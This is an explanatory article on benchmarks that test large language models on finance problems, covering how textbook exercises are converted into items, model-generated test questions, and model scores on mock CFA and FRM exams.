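# Benchmarking large language models on graduate-level financial reasoning

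## What counts as graduate-level financial reasoning?

Financial reasoning benchmarks are standardised tests of how well large language models solve finance problems. The problems come from university textbooks, practice versions of professional exams and experts who write new ones. They cover share and bond valuation, option pricing, company accounts, banking, monetary policy and risk management. Some researchers call this material "graduate-level", which suggests coursework for a master's degree in finance, but the description fits some questions much better than others.

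### Questions, answers and scores

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Each question and its answer key (the answer that the benchmark's makers count as correct) form one item. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, so a model that answers 600 of 800 items correctly scores 75%. Every item counts equally, whether it takes one line or a page of working. Makers often keep the answer keys of their main test set private because questions and answers can otherwise end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and the model may then repeat an answer it has seen.

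Finance benchmarks require a model to choose from several options, give a number or write an answer. In multiple-choice questions, the wrong options, called distractors, have to look plausible to someone who partly knows the subject. In a sample question on CFA Institute's *CFA Program Level I exam* page, candidates must identify a basic assumption of technical analysis, which forecasts prices from past prices. The correct answer is that prices move in persistent patterns. One distractor is that a share's market price approaches its intrinsic value over time, an assumption that other kinds of analyst do make. Random guessing earns about a third of the marks on three-option questions and half on true-or-false statements.

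Numerical answers are hard to guess, but grading them requires a tolerance, which is how far an answer may differ from the key and still count as correct. *XFINBENCH* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025), a benchmark of 4,235 items made from textbook exercises, generally accepts numbers within 0.5% of the key. About 42% of its items are true-or-false statements, 18% are multiple-choice questions with three options and 40% call for a number. A model that guessed on the first two types and got every calculation wrong would still score about 27%.

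Candidates answer written-answer questions in their own words or with their own workings, and a grader awards points. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) used another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, as the grader.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason in words before answering. *FinanceMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 1,200 calculation problems, tells the model to act as a financial expert, work step by step, and end with a sentence that states a single number. Program-of-thought prompting instead asks the model to write a short program. A computer runs the program to get the answer, so the model has to set up the problem correctly but does none of the arithmetic.

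Reasoning models depend less on chain-of-thought instructions because their developers have trained them to work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is an early example. Patel and colleagues found that chain-of-thought instructions raised the older GPT-4's accuracy on practice exams for financial analysts by 7.6 to 14.2 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, a reasoning model, did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions when given the instructions.

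### The CFA and FRM exams

Those practice exams belong to the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, in which the CFA Institute examines people who analyse investments and manage portfolios. A second qualification, the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certificate of the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), covers market, credit, operational and liquidity risk. Researchers typically test models on mock exams, which the CFA Institute and commercial preparation companies supply to candidates. The table shows the formats; the Level II count comes from the mock exams in the study by Patel and colleagues.

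| Exam | Questions | Form |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level I | 180 | Multiple choice, each question standing alone |
| CFA Level II | 88 | Multiple choice, four questions to a case |
| CFA Level III | 44 multiple-choice questions and 11 written-answer sets | All questions depend on a case |
| FRM Part I | 100 | Multiple choice |
| FRM Part II | 80 | Multiple choice |

Level I tests terms, concepts and formulas, and allows about 90 seconds per question. From Level II onwards, questions are based on vignettes, which are case descriptions that often include tables, and candidates have to pick out the relevant facts before applying a concept or formula. In the mock exams that Patel and colleagues assembled, the average prompt is 152 tokens (words or pieces of words) at Level I and 1,111 at Level II. The share of questions that need a calculation rises from 22% to 41%.

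Level III adds written answers. In one sample on CFA Institute's *CFA Program Level III exam* page, the candidate must determine which of three bonds best meets an adviser's objective and justify the choice. Each set of questions carries 12 points. For calculations, the correct number alone earns full credit, and showing the steps may earn partial credit.

Neither programme requires a graduate degree. Under CFA Institute's *CFA Program policies*, a person can enrol with a bachelor's degree, as an undergraduate who will sit Level I no more than 23 months before graduating, or with 4,000 hours of combined work and higher education over at least three years. The exams are still difficult. CFA Institute's *CFA Program exam information* page gives ten-year average pass rates of 41%, 45% and 52% for the three levels, and successful candidates report studying more than 300 hours for each. Candidates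 who pass all three also need 4,000 hours of relevant professional work to earn the charter.

The FRM has even looser entry requirements. GARP's *FRM FAQs* list no educational or professional prerequisites for registration, although certification requires two years of full-time work in risk management. Part I covers tools such as quantitative analysis and valuation models, and Part II covers their application to different kinds of risk. Candidates receive no formula sheet, so they have to memorise the formulas they need.

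### FinQA and TAT-QA

Early finance benchmarks were much less demanding than either exam. FinQA and TAT-QA, both from 2021, contain 8,281 and 16,552 examples based on text and tables in companies' financial reports. The model finds the right figures in the report and does a short calculation with them, a task Zhang and colleagues describe as quantity extraction with basic numerical reasoning.

Answering a FinQA-style question takes little finance theory, and a table from one of Zhao and colleagues' own problems helps show why. The table gives two years of accounts for two companies, and a FinQA-style question about it might be how fast Company A's revenue grew. Revenue was 5,000 in 2018 and 7,000 in 2019, so the answer is 2,000 / 5,000, or 40%. Anyone who can find the row and calculate a percentage will get it.

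Zhao and colleagues ask for the change in Company A's total liabilities under the proportionate consolidation method when its stake in Company B rises from a passive 15% to 50% at the start of 2019. The arithmetic is short, but the solver must know that the method adds A's share of B's liabilities to A's own, and that a passive 15% stake adds nothing. Neither rule can be worked out from the table. A's liabilities are therefore 1,200 in 2018 and 900 + 0.5 × 650 = 1,225 in 2019, an increase of 25.

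Zhang et al. and Zhao et al. both classify FinQA and TAT-QA as tests that require little financial knowledge. Each team was introducing a successor and had reason to stress the contrast, but they agree on what the older questions involve. Zhao et al. still rate FinQA and TAT-QA as "college" level, the same level they give their own benchmark, so a stated level appears to be a poor guide to how much finance a question demands.

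### Where the "graduate-level" label comes from

Zhang and colleagues call XFinBench graduate-level because it draws on three finance textbooks that they describe as graduate-level. The books suit rather different readers.

McGraw Hill presents the current edition of Ross's *Fundamentals of Corporate Finance* as a text for a first course in business or corporate finance, for both finance majors and non-majors. It assumes only basic algebra and accounting. Zhang and colleagues used an older edition, but given the book's title, that edition is unlikely to have been advanced.

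John Hull's book on derivatives (contracts such as options, whose value depends on the price of something else) has the best claim to being graduate-level. XFinBench draws on the ninth edition. In that edition's preface, reproduced on O'Reilly's *Options, Futures, and Other Derivatives* page, Hull recommends the book for graduate courses in business, economics and financial engineering, and says it can also suit advanced undergraduates with good quantitative skills. But the prerequisites are modest. In the fifth edition of *Options, futures & other derivatives*, Hull (2003) assumed one introductory course in finance, one in probability and statistics, and no prior knowledge of options.

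The level of the third book, Mishkin's *The Economics of Money, Banking and Financial Markets*, is less clear. Pearson lists the 2021 edition, which is later than the one in XFinBench, for money-and-banking and general economics courses, without naming a level. Money and banking is at least sometimes an undergraduate subject. Carbaugh writes in *Money, Banking, and Financial Institutions*, a competing textbook, that he has taught it to undergraduates, most of them in their third or fourth year. This is weak evidence against calling Mishkin's book graduate-level, because it comes from one professor's classes and he wrote a different book.

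The label is accurate for one book, wrong or at least generous for another, and uncertain for the third. Part of the trouble is that "graduate-level" has two meanings. It can mean only that graduate students study the material, which may well be introductory, since a master's programme in business may begin with a first course in finance. In the stronger sense, it means that the questions build on an undergraduate education in finance, and much of XFinBench does not.

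Individual items vary even more than the books do. In one XFinBench item, an investor wants to protect 100 Google shares with a put option, the right to sell at a set price. The option costs $37.50 per share, and the task is to find the cost of one contract. A contract covers 100 shares, so this item on a graduate topic requires only multiplying $37.50 by 100 to get $3,750.

An item about the fictional Avondale Corporation takes a few more steps. Its shares will pay $1.50 in one year and a final $45 in two years, and investors require a return of 15%. The solver has to find two equal annual payments that would have the same total value today. The existing payments are worth 1.50 / 1.15 + 45 / 1.15² = $35.33. Two payments of *D* dollars are worth *D* / 1.15 + *D* / 1.15² = 1.6257*D*, so *D* is $21.73. The calculation uses the time value of money, which the current edition of Ross introduces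 in its fifth chapter.

Other items are much harder. Zhang and colleagues discuss one on an American option, which the holder may exercise at any time before it expires. The solver builds a binomial tree, a branching diagram of possible future prices, and checks at each point whether exercising immediately pays more than waiting. OpenAI's o1 did not account for early exercise and also made a rounding error. Such items are closer to graduate-level reasoning, but the annotators marked 56.1% of all items in the benchmark as tests of terminology.

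Three people with master's degrees in finance, who had taken courses covering the three textbooks, answered a sample of 1,000 XFinBench items without books and under time limits. They scored 79.8%, so the set as a whole is not easy for people with graduate training.

Zhao and colleagues call the problems in FinanceMath college-level. They compared two holders of the CFA qualification with two non-experts on 50 problems. Without books, the experts averaged 73% and the non-experts 58%. When all four could correct their mistakes using textbooks and the internet, the averages rose to 92% and 84%. Four people are too few for firm conclusions, but a good part of the difficulty seems to come from facts and formulas that a non-expert can look up.

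Readers can safely infer from "graduate-level" or "college-level" that many of the questions require terms and methods from a university finance course, which most of FinQA's questions did not. They can't infer that a question requires a long chain of reasoning or that only a graduate could answer it. GARP describes its own exam more carefully, putting the mathematics at the level of an advanced undergraduate or introductory graduate course in finance. That description would also fit the harder part of XFinBench. The CFA exam is difficult to place on an academic scale because it tests the breadth that a practitioner needs, including ethical and professional standards, which make up 15 to 20% of Level I.

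Doctoral students in finance learn to derive results as well as apply them. A doctoral exam might require students to derive Stephen Ross's arbitrage pricing theory, which relates an asset's expected return to its exposure to common sources of risk, and to state the assumptions behind it. The answer formats of XFinBench and FinanceMath exclude such a task. Every FinanceMath answer is a number, and for XFinBench, Zhang and colleagues converted open-ended textbook questions into items answered with true or false, one of three options, or a number. The written part of CFA Level III does require explanation, but in the CFA Institute's samples candidates justify a recommendation or discuss a weakness in a company's risk management, and none of the samples involves a proof.

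## How are textbook exercises turned into test questions?

Finance textbooks are a convenient source of test material because they contain hundreds of exercises and usually have a solution manual. But authors write the exercises to teach, and many have several parts. Others ask for a discussion, which a program can't mark against an answer key. Benchmark makers therefore rewrite the exercises, which can change what they test.

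### Splitting calculations

To build XFinBench, Zhang and colleagues downloaded the three textbooks and their solution manuals, and three annotators collected 2,018 end-of-chapter exercises. The team assigned 813 exercises on basic concepts to become true-or-false statements, 624 on applying a strategy or model to become multiple-choice questions, and 858 with numerical work to become calculations. These numbers add up to more than 2,018 because the team assigned some exercises to two question types. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the manuals' answers to rewrite the exercises into 6,227 items, about three per exercise.

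One exercise concerns an investment that pays $4,600 a year, starting a year from now, when investors require a return of 8%. The student must find its value if the payments last 15, 40 or 75 years, or forever. The value today of *t* yearly payments of *C* at a rate *r* is

*C* × (1 − 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*) / *r*

As *t* grows, the term 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t* shrinks towards zero, so endless payments are worth *C* / *r*. The instructions for GPT-4o show this exercise split into four questions, each with a single number as the correct answer.

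| Payments last | Value of $1 a year | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | $8.5595 | $39,373.60 |
| 40 years | $11.9246 | $54,853.22 |
| 75 years | $12.4611 | $57,320.99 |
| Forever | $12.5000 | $57,500.00 |

A student who works through all four parts sees that the payments after year 75 add only $179.01, as the manual notes. None of the four items tests this. All four require nearly the same knowledge, so whether a model has learned the formula can determine its marks on all of them. XFinBench therefore contains fewer independent tests than items.

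The benchmark scores only the final number, so it doesn't test the choice of method either. A model that wrongly used the formula for endless payments on the 75-year item would answer $57,500, which is 0.31% above the answer key and within the 0.5% tolerance.

Other items leave out the hard part of the problem. In one, a maker of motor homes plans to sell 19,000 campers a year at $12,000 each. The new campers would also raise sales of its $45,000 motor homes by 4,500 and reduce sales of its $85,000 coaches by 900. An analyst deciding whether to go ahead would count all three effects, for a total of $228 million + $202.5 million − $76.5 million = $354 million in added sales. But the item covers only camper sales, so the answer is 19,000 × $12,000 = $228 million.

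### Rewriting discussion questions

Discussion questions need a bigger change. In one exercise, a company treasurer is choosing between forward contracts, which fix an exchange rate in advance, and options to protect the company against currency movements. The student must discuss the pros and cons of each. According to the manual, a forward contract removes uncertainty but can leave the company worse off than if it had done nothing, while an option limits losses but costs money up front.

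In their examples for GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues break this answer into separate statements. A true one is that hedging with options involves an up-front cost, and a false one is that hedging with forward contracts does. To create false statements, GPT-4o could replace a word with its opposite, swap two things in a comparison or change a qualifier, for example from "possible" to "impossible".

The student had to think of the relevant considerations and weigh them, whereas the model only has to recognise whether one of them is correct. Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to leave words such as "because" out of the statements. This probably stops a statement from giving away its own answer, but it also removes the reasons that made up most of the original answer.

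For multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o wrote one correct option and two distractors of similar wording and length. One distractor was supposed to reflect a misunderstanding of the exercise, and GPT-4o made up the other. The resulting question can be much shallower than the exercise. In one exercise, an airline announces that it will pay its suppliers in 45 days instead of 30 to control costs and improve its cash flow, and students must explain why all firms don't do the same. According to the manual, the reason is that payment terms are part of the price a firm negotiates with its suppliers. In the multiple-choice version, the task is to pick a reason for the airline's announcement, and the correct option is to optimise cash flow. The original exercise already states that reason, and the new question doesn't test the argument about negotiated prices.

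### Checking the items

GPT-4o then checked the items it had written, using the original exercise and the manual's answer. It was asked to reply yes or no, without explanation, to whether the answer was definitely correct, whether the item contained the essential background and, for multiple choice, whether both distractors were definitely wrong. It also looked for true statements that gave away the answer to a false statement from the same exercise.

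Zhang and colleagues report discarding 35.2% of the items at this stage, which would leave about 4,035. The benchmark has 4,235, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The researchers put 1,000 items in a validation set for developers and 3,235 in a test set, whose answers they keep private.

Three evaluators finishing master's degrees in finance rated each item from 1 to 5. The average rating was at least 4 for 97.1% of items on fluency, 96.8% on completeness (97.7% according to an appendix) and 98.0% on correctness of the answer. The ratings cover the published validation and test sets, so the 2% of items that averaged below 4 on correctness, about 85 items, appear to remain in those sets.

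The evaluators could also see the original exercises and answers, so their ratings are good evidence that the items agree with the manuals but weaker evidence that the items are fair to a solver who sees nothing else. In one item, the fictional Huff Co. sells 5 million shares at $16, and the price rises to $19.50 within minutes. The company also pays $250,000 in indirect costs. Asked for the total indirect costs, GPT-4o answers $250,000, but the answer key gives $17.75 million, which includes the $17.5 million ($3.50 × 5 million) that Huff gave up by selling the shares too cheaply. Zhang and colleagues count GPT-4o's answer as a reasoning error. A student who had just read the chapter might know to include the lost proceeds, but the item uses "indirect costs" only for the $250,000.

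Even the examples that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o contain mistakes. One exercise asks students to rank three interest rates, first when long-term rates are above short-term rates and then when they are below. The examples specify only the first case, yet they label as true both that one rate is smaller than another and that it is larger, which is the answer for the second case. It isn't clear how many such mistakes reached the benchmark, but anyone using it should allow for some wrong answers in the answer key.

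### Capability labels and the knowledge bank

Zhang and colleagues also labelled each item with one or two of five capabilities. Three annotators chose the labels, and a label stayed if at least two agreed.

| Label | What it covers | Share of items | Share of these that are calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology understanding | Terms, concepts and accounting principles | 56.1% | 1.0% |
| Temporal reasoning | Cash flows and other data over time | 21.7% | 89.5% |
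| Future forecasting | Likely trends, such as in interest rates | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Scenario planning | Effects of different possible futures | 7.6% | 88.6% |
| Numerical modelling | A company's or product's financial performance | 17.2% | 98.8% |

The labels largely follow the answer format. A model that does worse on temporal reasoning than on terminology may have trouble with time, or it may be worse at calculating exact numbers than at judging statements. Some labels also suggest a harder skill than the items require. One "future forecasting" item asks what happens to the demand for money in Keynes's model when interest rates rise. A student can answer it by remembering the model, without forecasting anything.

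Zhang and colleagues built a knowledge bank of 3,032 finance terms to test whether models improve when given relevant knowledge. They took the terms from the textbooks' indexes, and annotators copied the matching passages from the pages listed there. Terms that share pages often share a passage, so the bank has only 1,766 different definitions, about a third of which contain a formula. Annotators then linked each exercise to one to three terms from the same chapter, and two of them again had to agree.

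An index entry doesn't always lead to a definition. The passage for "American call option" describes an approximate way to price one but doesn't define it. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues report that evaluators rated the linked terms helpful for 91.2% of items, the lowest of the four ratings.

### FAMMA: keeping the open questions

For *FAMMA*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) relied more on people to select and edit questions. Seven volunteers with scientific or technical backgrounds gathered about 2,100 questions from textbooks, exams and course quizzes, including MIT's online course materials and quizzes from a Chinese university. They rewrote some questions and added new ones. Each question had to be at least as hard as CFA Level I and include a table, chart or other image. Most questions are in English, over a fifth are in Chinese, and the rest are in French.

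Annotators removed about 5% of the questions because they were duplicated, irrelevant or too simple, and revised or rewrote 13% of the explanations. The final set has 1,945 items, although the counts by language add up to 1,975. Two annotators agreed on the labels for about 80% of the items, and they settled the rest by discussion.

Nearly half of FAMMA's items remain open questions. In one, the solver sees a diagram of the profits from a combination of options and must work out how to reproduce it. In another, the solver must calculate expected values and then decide whether a random process has the Markov property, meaning that its future depends only on its present state. These items keep more of the original task than a three-option version would, but Xue and colleagues had to use GPT-4o to decide whether each answer was correct.

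A set added later has 103 questions by practitioners in quantitative finance, with private answers. The reasoning model o1 scored 88% on the older set, while the paper gives both 51% and 60% as its score on the new one. Leaked answers could explain part of the drop, but the new questions may also be harder. The new set has only about 34 distinct questions, which appear in three languages and are built from seven basic problems.

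### Generating questions from the chapters

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) took a newer approach in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. They removed the exercises from Ivo Welch's textbook *Corporate Finance* to avoid copying them, then generated 685 corporate finance items from the remaining text. They used the chapters to define 20 topics, such as taxes and capital structure.

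For each chapter, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first summarised the concepts and how they depend on one another. It then wrote a solution in which each step applies something from the chapter, and finally a question to fit that solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked the steps, the correct answer and the incorrect options. If an item failed the final check, Gemini could revise it up to three times.

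In one item, the model has to calculate a company's ratios of liabilities to assets and of financial debt to capital after investors exchange all its convertible bonds for shares. Before the exchange, the ordinary shares are worth $300 million, the bonds $200 million and the preferred shares $100 million. Other liabilities are $400 million, including $200 million of financial debt, so total assets are $1,000 million. After the exchange, the bonds are equity, so liabilities are 400 / 1,000 = 40% of assets. Financial debt is 200 / (200 + 600) = 25% of capital, which Islam and colleagues define as financial debt plus equity.

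Each distractor is the result of a specific mistake. Forgetting the exchange gives 60% and 50%, treating preferred shares as debt gives 50% and 37.5%, and counting every liability as financial debt gives 40% and 40%. These distractors are more useful than made-up options because a wrong answer suggests which mistake the model made.

Of 800 candidate items, 772 passed the final check at the first attempt. Islam and colleagues removed 104 as near-duplicates. A doctoral student in finance then solved a random sample of 80 items and found no wrong answer keys. The student also found none among 47 items that Gemini or Claude had got wrong, where a wrong key was more likely. These results are encouraging, but they reflect one person's judgement, and finding no errors in a random sample of 80 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%.

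The method also spreads questions more evenly across topics. If *p* is the share of items in each of *N* topics, Islam and colleagues measure evenness as −Σ *p* log *p* / log *N*, which equals 1 when every topic has the same number of items. Their benchmark scores 0.997, compared with 0.845 for the corporate finance part of XFinBench. But they took the topics from Welch's chapters and generated a fixed number of questions for each chapter, so their benchmark was bound to score well.

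Each test question is multiple choice with five options. Some questions are meant to test "creating", or designing or formulating something new, but a model answering them only selects an option. These questions were also the hardest to produce. Across the team's finance and machine learning benchmarks, they passed 80% of verification attempts, compared with 96 to 98% for the other types.

### When models write tests for models

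XFinBench used GPT-4o to write and check its items, then tested GPT-4o on them. This could bias the results in its favor. GPT-4o may have discarded sound items that it misinterpreted, leaving a test that suited it better. It may also process its own wording more accurately than another model's.

*Silencer* (2025) reports such self-bias on mathematics and language tasks when models were tested on benchmarks they had generated. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) attributes self-bias in machine translation to two causes. A model that writes both the text and the reference translation avoids texts it can't translate well, and it translates text in its own style more accurately. However, the differences in style are minimal in widely used languages.

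XFinBench is less exposed than those benchmarks because its questions and answers come from textbooks and most of its wording is ordinary English. GPT-4o also scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63.6% against 64.1%, so any advantage it had was not enough to put it first. Measuring that advantage would require a comparison with the same exercises rewritten by another model.

The newer benchmark is more concerning because a model invented the questions as well as wording them. Islam and colleagues used different companies' models for writing and checking, which makes it less likely that both would miss the same mistake. But on the four types of corporate finance item, Gemini, the writer, scored 93% to 99% and Claude, the checker, scored 89% to 95%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no part in making the test, scored 78% to 84%. The gap may only mean that Gemini and Claude are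 better at corporate finance. Islam and colleagues could test this by having GPT-5.4 write a version, but they report only one pairing of writer and checker.

Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) used a model more narrowly in *JFinBench*. They converted questions from six Japanese certification exams into 321 items. A coding agent wrote the conversion software, and a person verified every item. This leaves much less room for a model to influence the content, but it requires exam questions that already suit automatic marking.

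### Copyright and solution manuals

Zhang and colleagues state that they followed copyright and licensing rules and took the books and manuals from publicly available sites. But files can be posted publicly without the publisher's permission. Publishers have long objected to the sale of solution manuals, which are meant for instructors. Publishers Weekly's *Settlement Halts Pirates* (2005) describes how Wiley, Pearson and Thomson settled lawsuits against people who sold unauthorised copies on eBay.

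Writing new solutions may not avoid the copyright problem. In its *Amended Complaint* (2023) against Chegg, a company that sells answers to textbook questions, the publisher Pearson claimed exclusive rights over its end-of-chapter questions and the preparation of answers to them. Chegg (2021) had argued that Pearson's rights did not prevent others from creating solutions independently. According to Brigham Young University's summary, *Three Closed Cases*, the parties settled in December 2024 and the court closed the case. The settlement left open whether Pearson's rights cover independently written answers.

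Because of these rights, copying exercises word for word is the riskiest way to build and share a benchmark. Rewritten items in XFinBench often keep the original story and numbers. The investment items, for example, have the same payment, rate and answers as the textbook exercise. Keeping the test answers private gives limited protection against leaks when the manual is already online. Islam and colleagues' approach reduces both problems by leaving the exercises out, but without the manual's answers, the model has to write the answer key and an expert has to check it.

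## Can models pass professional finance exams?

A professional exam gives researchers an outside syllabus and a passing standard meant for humans. If they built a test from textbook exercises, they would have to decide what to cover and what score is good enough. The CFA Institute bases its syllabus on a study of what investment professionals do in practice, and examiners write questions to match. As CFA Institute's *Where Theory Meets Practice* explains, charterholders (people who already have the qualification) then recommend the passing score.

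Since 2025, the best models have passed mock exams for all three CFA levels under researchers' pass rules. Those rules are rough, and a much larger benchmark from 2026 seems at first to show far lower scores.

### Why researchers use mock exams

Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues point out in *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (2023) that the CFA Institute doesn't release past exams. Researchers therefore test models on mock exams, some from the institute's practice packs and others from a company called AnalystPrep.

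Mock exams carry a lower risk of contamination than free material because candidates pay for them. But a commercial company may write simpler cases or less subtle distractors than the institute does, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge about their own Level III questions. Passing a mock exam is therefore only an indication of how a model would do on the real one.

### What counts as a pass

Researchers need a passing score to make that forecast, but the CFA Institute doesn't publish one as a percentage. The table compares the rules Patel and colleagues adopted from earlier work with the scores the institute does publish.

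| Exam | Researchers' rule | CFA Institute's passing score |
|---|---|---|
| Level I | 70% overall and 60% in every topic | 1600 on a scale from 1000 to 1900 |
| Level II | 60% overall and 50% in every topic | 2600 on a scale from 2000 to 2900 |
| Level III | 63%, averaged over the multiple-choice and written parts | 3600 on a scale from 3000 to 3900 |

The first two rules come from Callanan and colleagues, who relied on candidates' reports on Reddit. The average passing score in those reports was 65% for Level I in December 2019 and 71.1% in February 2021, and an estimated 62.8% for Level II in June 2019. The Level III figure comes from 300Hours, an exam-preparation website. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) cites the same website but gives the threshold as 63% in some places and 65% in others. One model in the paper, Palmyra-fin, scored 63.4%,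 which passes only under the lower threshold.

CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results* says the percentage of correct answers needed to pass varies slightly, because the scale adjusts for the difficulty of each version of the exam. The passing score of 1600 is two-thirds of the way along the Level I scale, but that doesn't mean candidates must answer two-thirds of the questions correctly. Candidates never learn how many they got right, so the figures on Reddit must be their own reconstructions.

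CFA Institute sets its passing standard using a modified Angoff method. In the basic method, judges estimate the probability that a just-competent candidate would answer each question correctly. If they estimate 80% for one question and 50% for another, the two add 1.3 correct answers to the recommended passing score. The institute's Board of Governors makes the final decision. According to the institute's *CFA® exam results and pass rates*, it then applies the same standard to later exams, adjusting for difficulty, until the curriculum or the candidates change significantly.

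The researchers set a minimum score for each topic, but CFA Institute states that the real exam has no such minimums and that a strong topic can make up for a weak one. Ethics gets special treatment only when a candidate is close to the passing score, where the ethics result can change a fail to a pass or a pass to a fail.

Topic minimums also make results depend much more on chance, because some topics have very few questions. Alternative investments made up 3.4% of the two Level II exams in the 2023 study, or about six questions. A model with a 70% chance of answering each one correctly would still get fewer than half right about 7% of the time, and so fail the whole exam.

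### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

Callanan and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 five Level I and two Level II mock CFA exams. Answering directly, ChatGPT scored 58.8% on Level I and 46.6% on Level II, and GPT-4 scored 73.2% and 57.4%. The researchers also tried chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes other exam questions with their correct answers. Across all the prompting methods, ChatGPT's best scores were 63.0% on Level I and 47.6% on Level II, and GPT-4's were 74.6% and 61.4%.

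The researchers concluded that ChatGPT would probably fail both levels, while GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing both with the better prompts. GPT-4's score of 61.4% at Level II was above the researchers' pass mark of 60% but below the 62.8% that candidates had estimated. With only 176 questions, the margin of error is also about 7 percentage points either way, so it is unclear from this result whether GPT-4 was good enough to pass.

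The researchers called GPT-4's result without special prompting "unclear", but it failed by their own rule because its overall score was too low and it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly in ethics, economics and portfolio management. Patel and colleagues later reported the result inconsistently, writing in their introduction that GPT-4 failed Level II in the 2023 study but listing it as a pass in their summary table.

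Level II was harder than Level I for both models. Callanan and colleagues suggest that the long case descriptions made the useful facts harder to find, that the questions went deeper into each topic, and that many more of them depended on tables. Chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4 more at Level II than at Level I, perhaps because it let the model work through the case step by step.

At Level I, the same prompting sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. The researchers read these cases and found that a lack of financial knowledge caused 55% of them for ChatGPT and 50% for GPT-4. A model that had written down a false premise tended to base the rest of its answer on it, so guessing directly among the three options was sometimes safer.

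### The 2024 and 2025 results

Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues (2024), in *The State of the Art of Large Language Models on Chartered Financial Analyst Exams*, also tested models on Level III. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed the first two levels, but no model passed all three. GPT-4o scored 88.1% on Level I and 76.7% on Level II with chain-of-thought prompting, according to figures reproduced by Patel and colleagues. On Level III, it scored 63.4% on the multiple-choice questions but only 46.2% on the written ones, an average of 54.8%.

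By July 2025, models could also pass a mock CFA Level III exam. Shetty and colleagues tested 23 models on 60 multiple-choice and 43 written questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first with 79.1%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 77.3%. The leading models mostly scored between 71% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but their scores varied much more on the written ones. A human expert and a language model each graded the written answers, and leading models passed under both graders.

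These scores are somewhat inflated because each combines a model's best multiple-choice result with its best written result, even if the two came from different prompting methods. A human candidate can't choose the better of several attempts after seeing the marks. But o4-mini beat the threshold by at least 14 points, and selecting the best results probably doesn't explain a margin that large.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,560 multiple-choice questions from official mock exams at all three levels. Models designed for reasoning and accuracy consistently did better than the others.

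In December 2025, Patel and colleagues reported results for six reasoning models and three older ones on 980 questions from eight mock exams. The table gives the scores without chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 58.9% | 43.8% | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 73.3% | 55.7% | 59.8% | 57.8% |
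| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 71.6% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.9% | 85.2% | 81.1% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.6% | 89.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4 | 94.8% | 85.2% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 94.3% | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.7% | 92.6% | 84.1% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 86.6% |

All six reasoning models passed all three levels. The highest score was 97.6%, on Level I, although the paper's abstract lists it under Level II. With chain-of-thought prompting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% on the Level III multiple-choice questions and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on the written ones.

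Even the weakest reasoning model beat the overall threshold by more than 20 points at Levels I and II, so the exact threshold no longer matters there. The margin is smaller at Level III, where GPT-5 averaged 72.7% without chain-of-thought prompting and a language model graded its written answers.

Easier questions can't explain most of the improvement at Levels I and II, because the new exams were about as hard for the older models as those in the 2023 study. Answering directly, GPT-4 scored 73.2% on the 2023 Level I questions and 73.3% on the new ones, and ChatGPT scored 58.8% and 58.9%. At Level II, both did slightly worse on the new questions. The Level I scores barely changed even though the share of questions that need a calculation fell from 42% in the 2023 study to 22% in this one, after a change in the curriculum.

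GPT-4o's written score on Level III rose from 46.2% in the 2024 study to 66.7% in the 2025 one, both with chain-of-thought prompting. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to new mock exams and a newer version of the model, but they can't separate the two effects, so some of the apparent progress may come from the change in exams.

### What the models still got wrong

Ethics was the most persistent weakness at Level II. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each missed 11 of the 24 ethics questions when using chain-of-thought prompting, nearly half of their mistakes at that level. GPT-5 missed four.

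In one question that GPT-5 got wrong, an analyst and his supervisor build a computer model for choosing investments, for their personal use. Their employer reviews it and doesn't want it, so they sell it to a pension manager and tell the employer about the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules because they lacked prior written consent. According to the answer key, neither had, because they had offered the model to their employer first and disclosed the sale. GPT-5 used a relevant rule but applied it too strictly.

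At Level III, GPT-5 missed nine of 12 multiple-choice questions on performance measurement, Gemini 3.0 Pro missed eight, and Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 missed seven each. The researchers' Level III rule has no topic minimum, but four of the six reasoning models would have failed if the 50% minimum from Level II had applied to these questions. Because 12 questions are too few to decide whether anyone passes an exam, those failures would have reflected the rule more than the models' ability.

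### How FinExam-10K was built

A larger benchmark can measure performance on these topics and levels more precisely. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,198 multiple-choice questions covering the three CFA levels and both parts of the FRM. The questions come from preparation materials and exclude official content from the CFA Institute and GARP.

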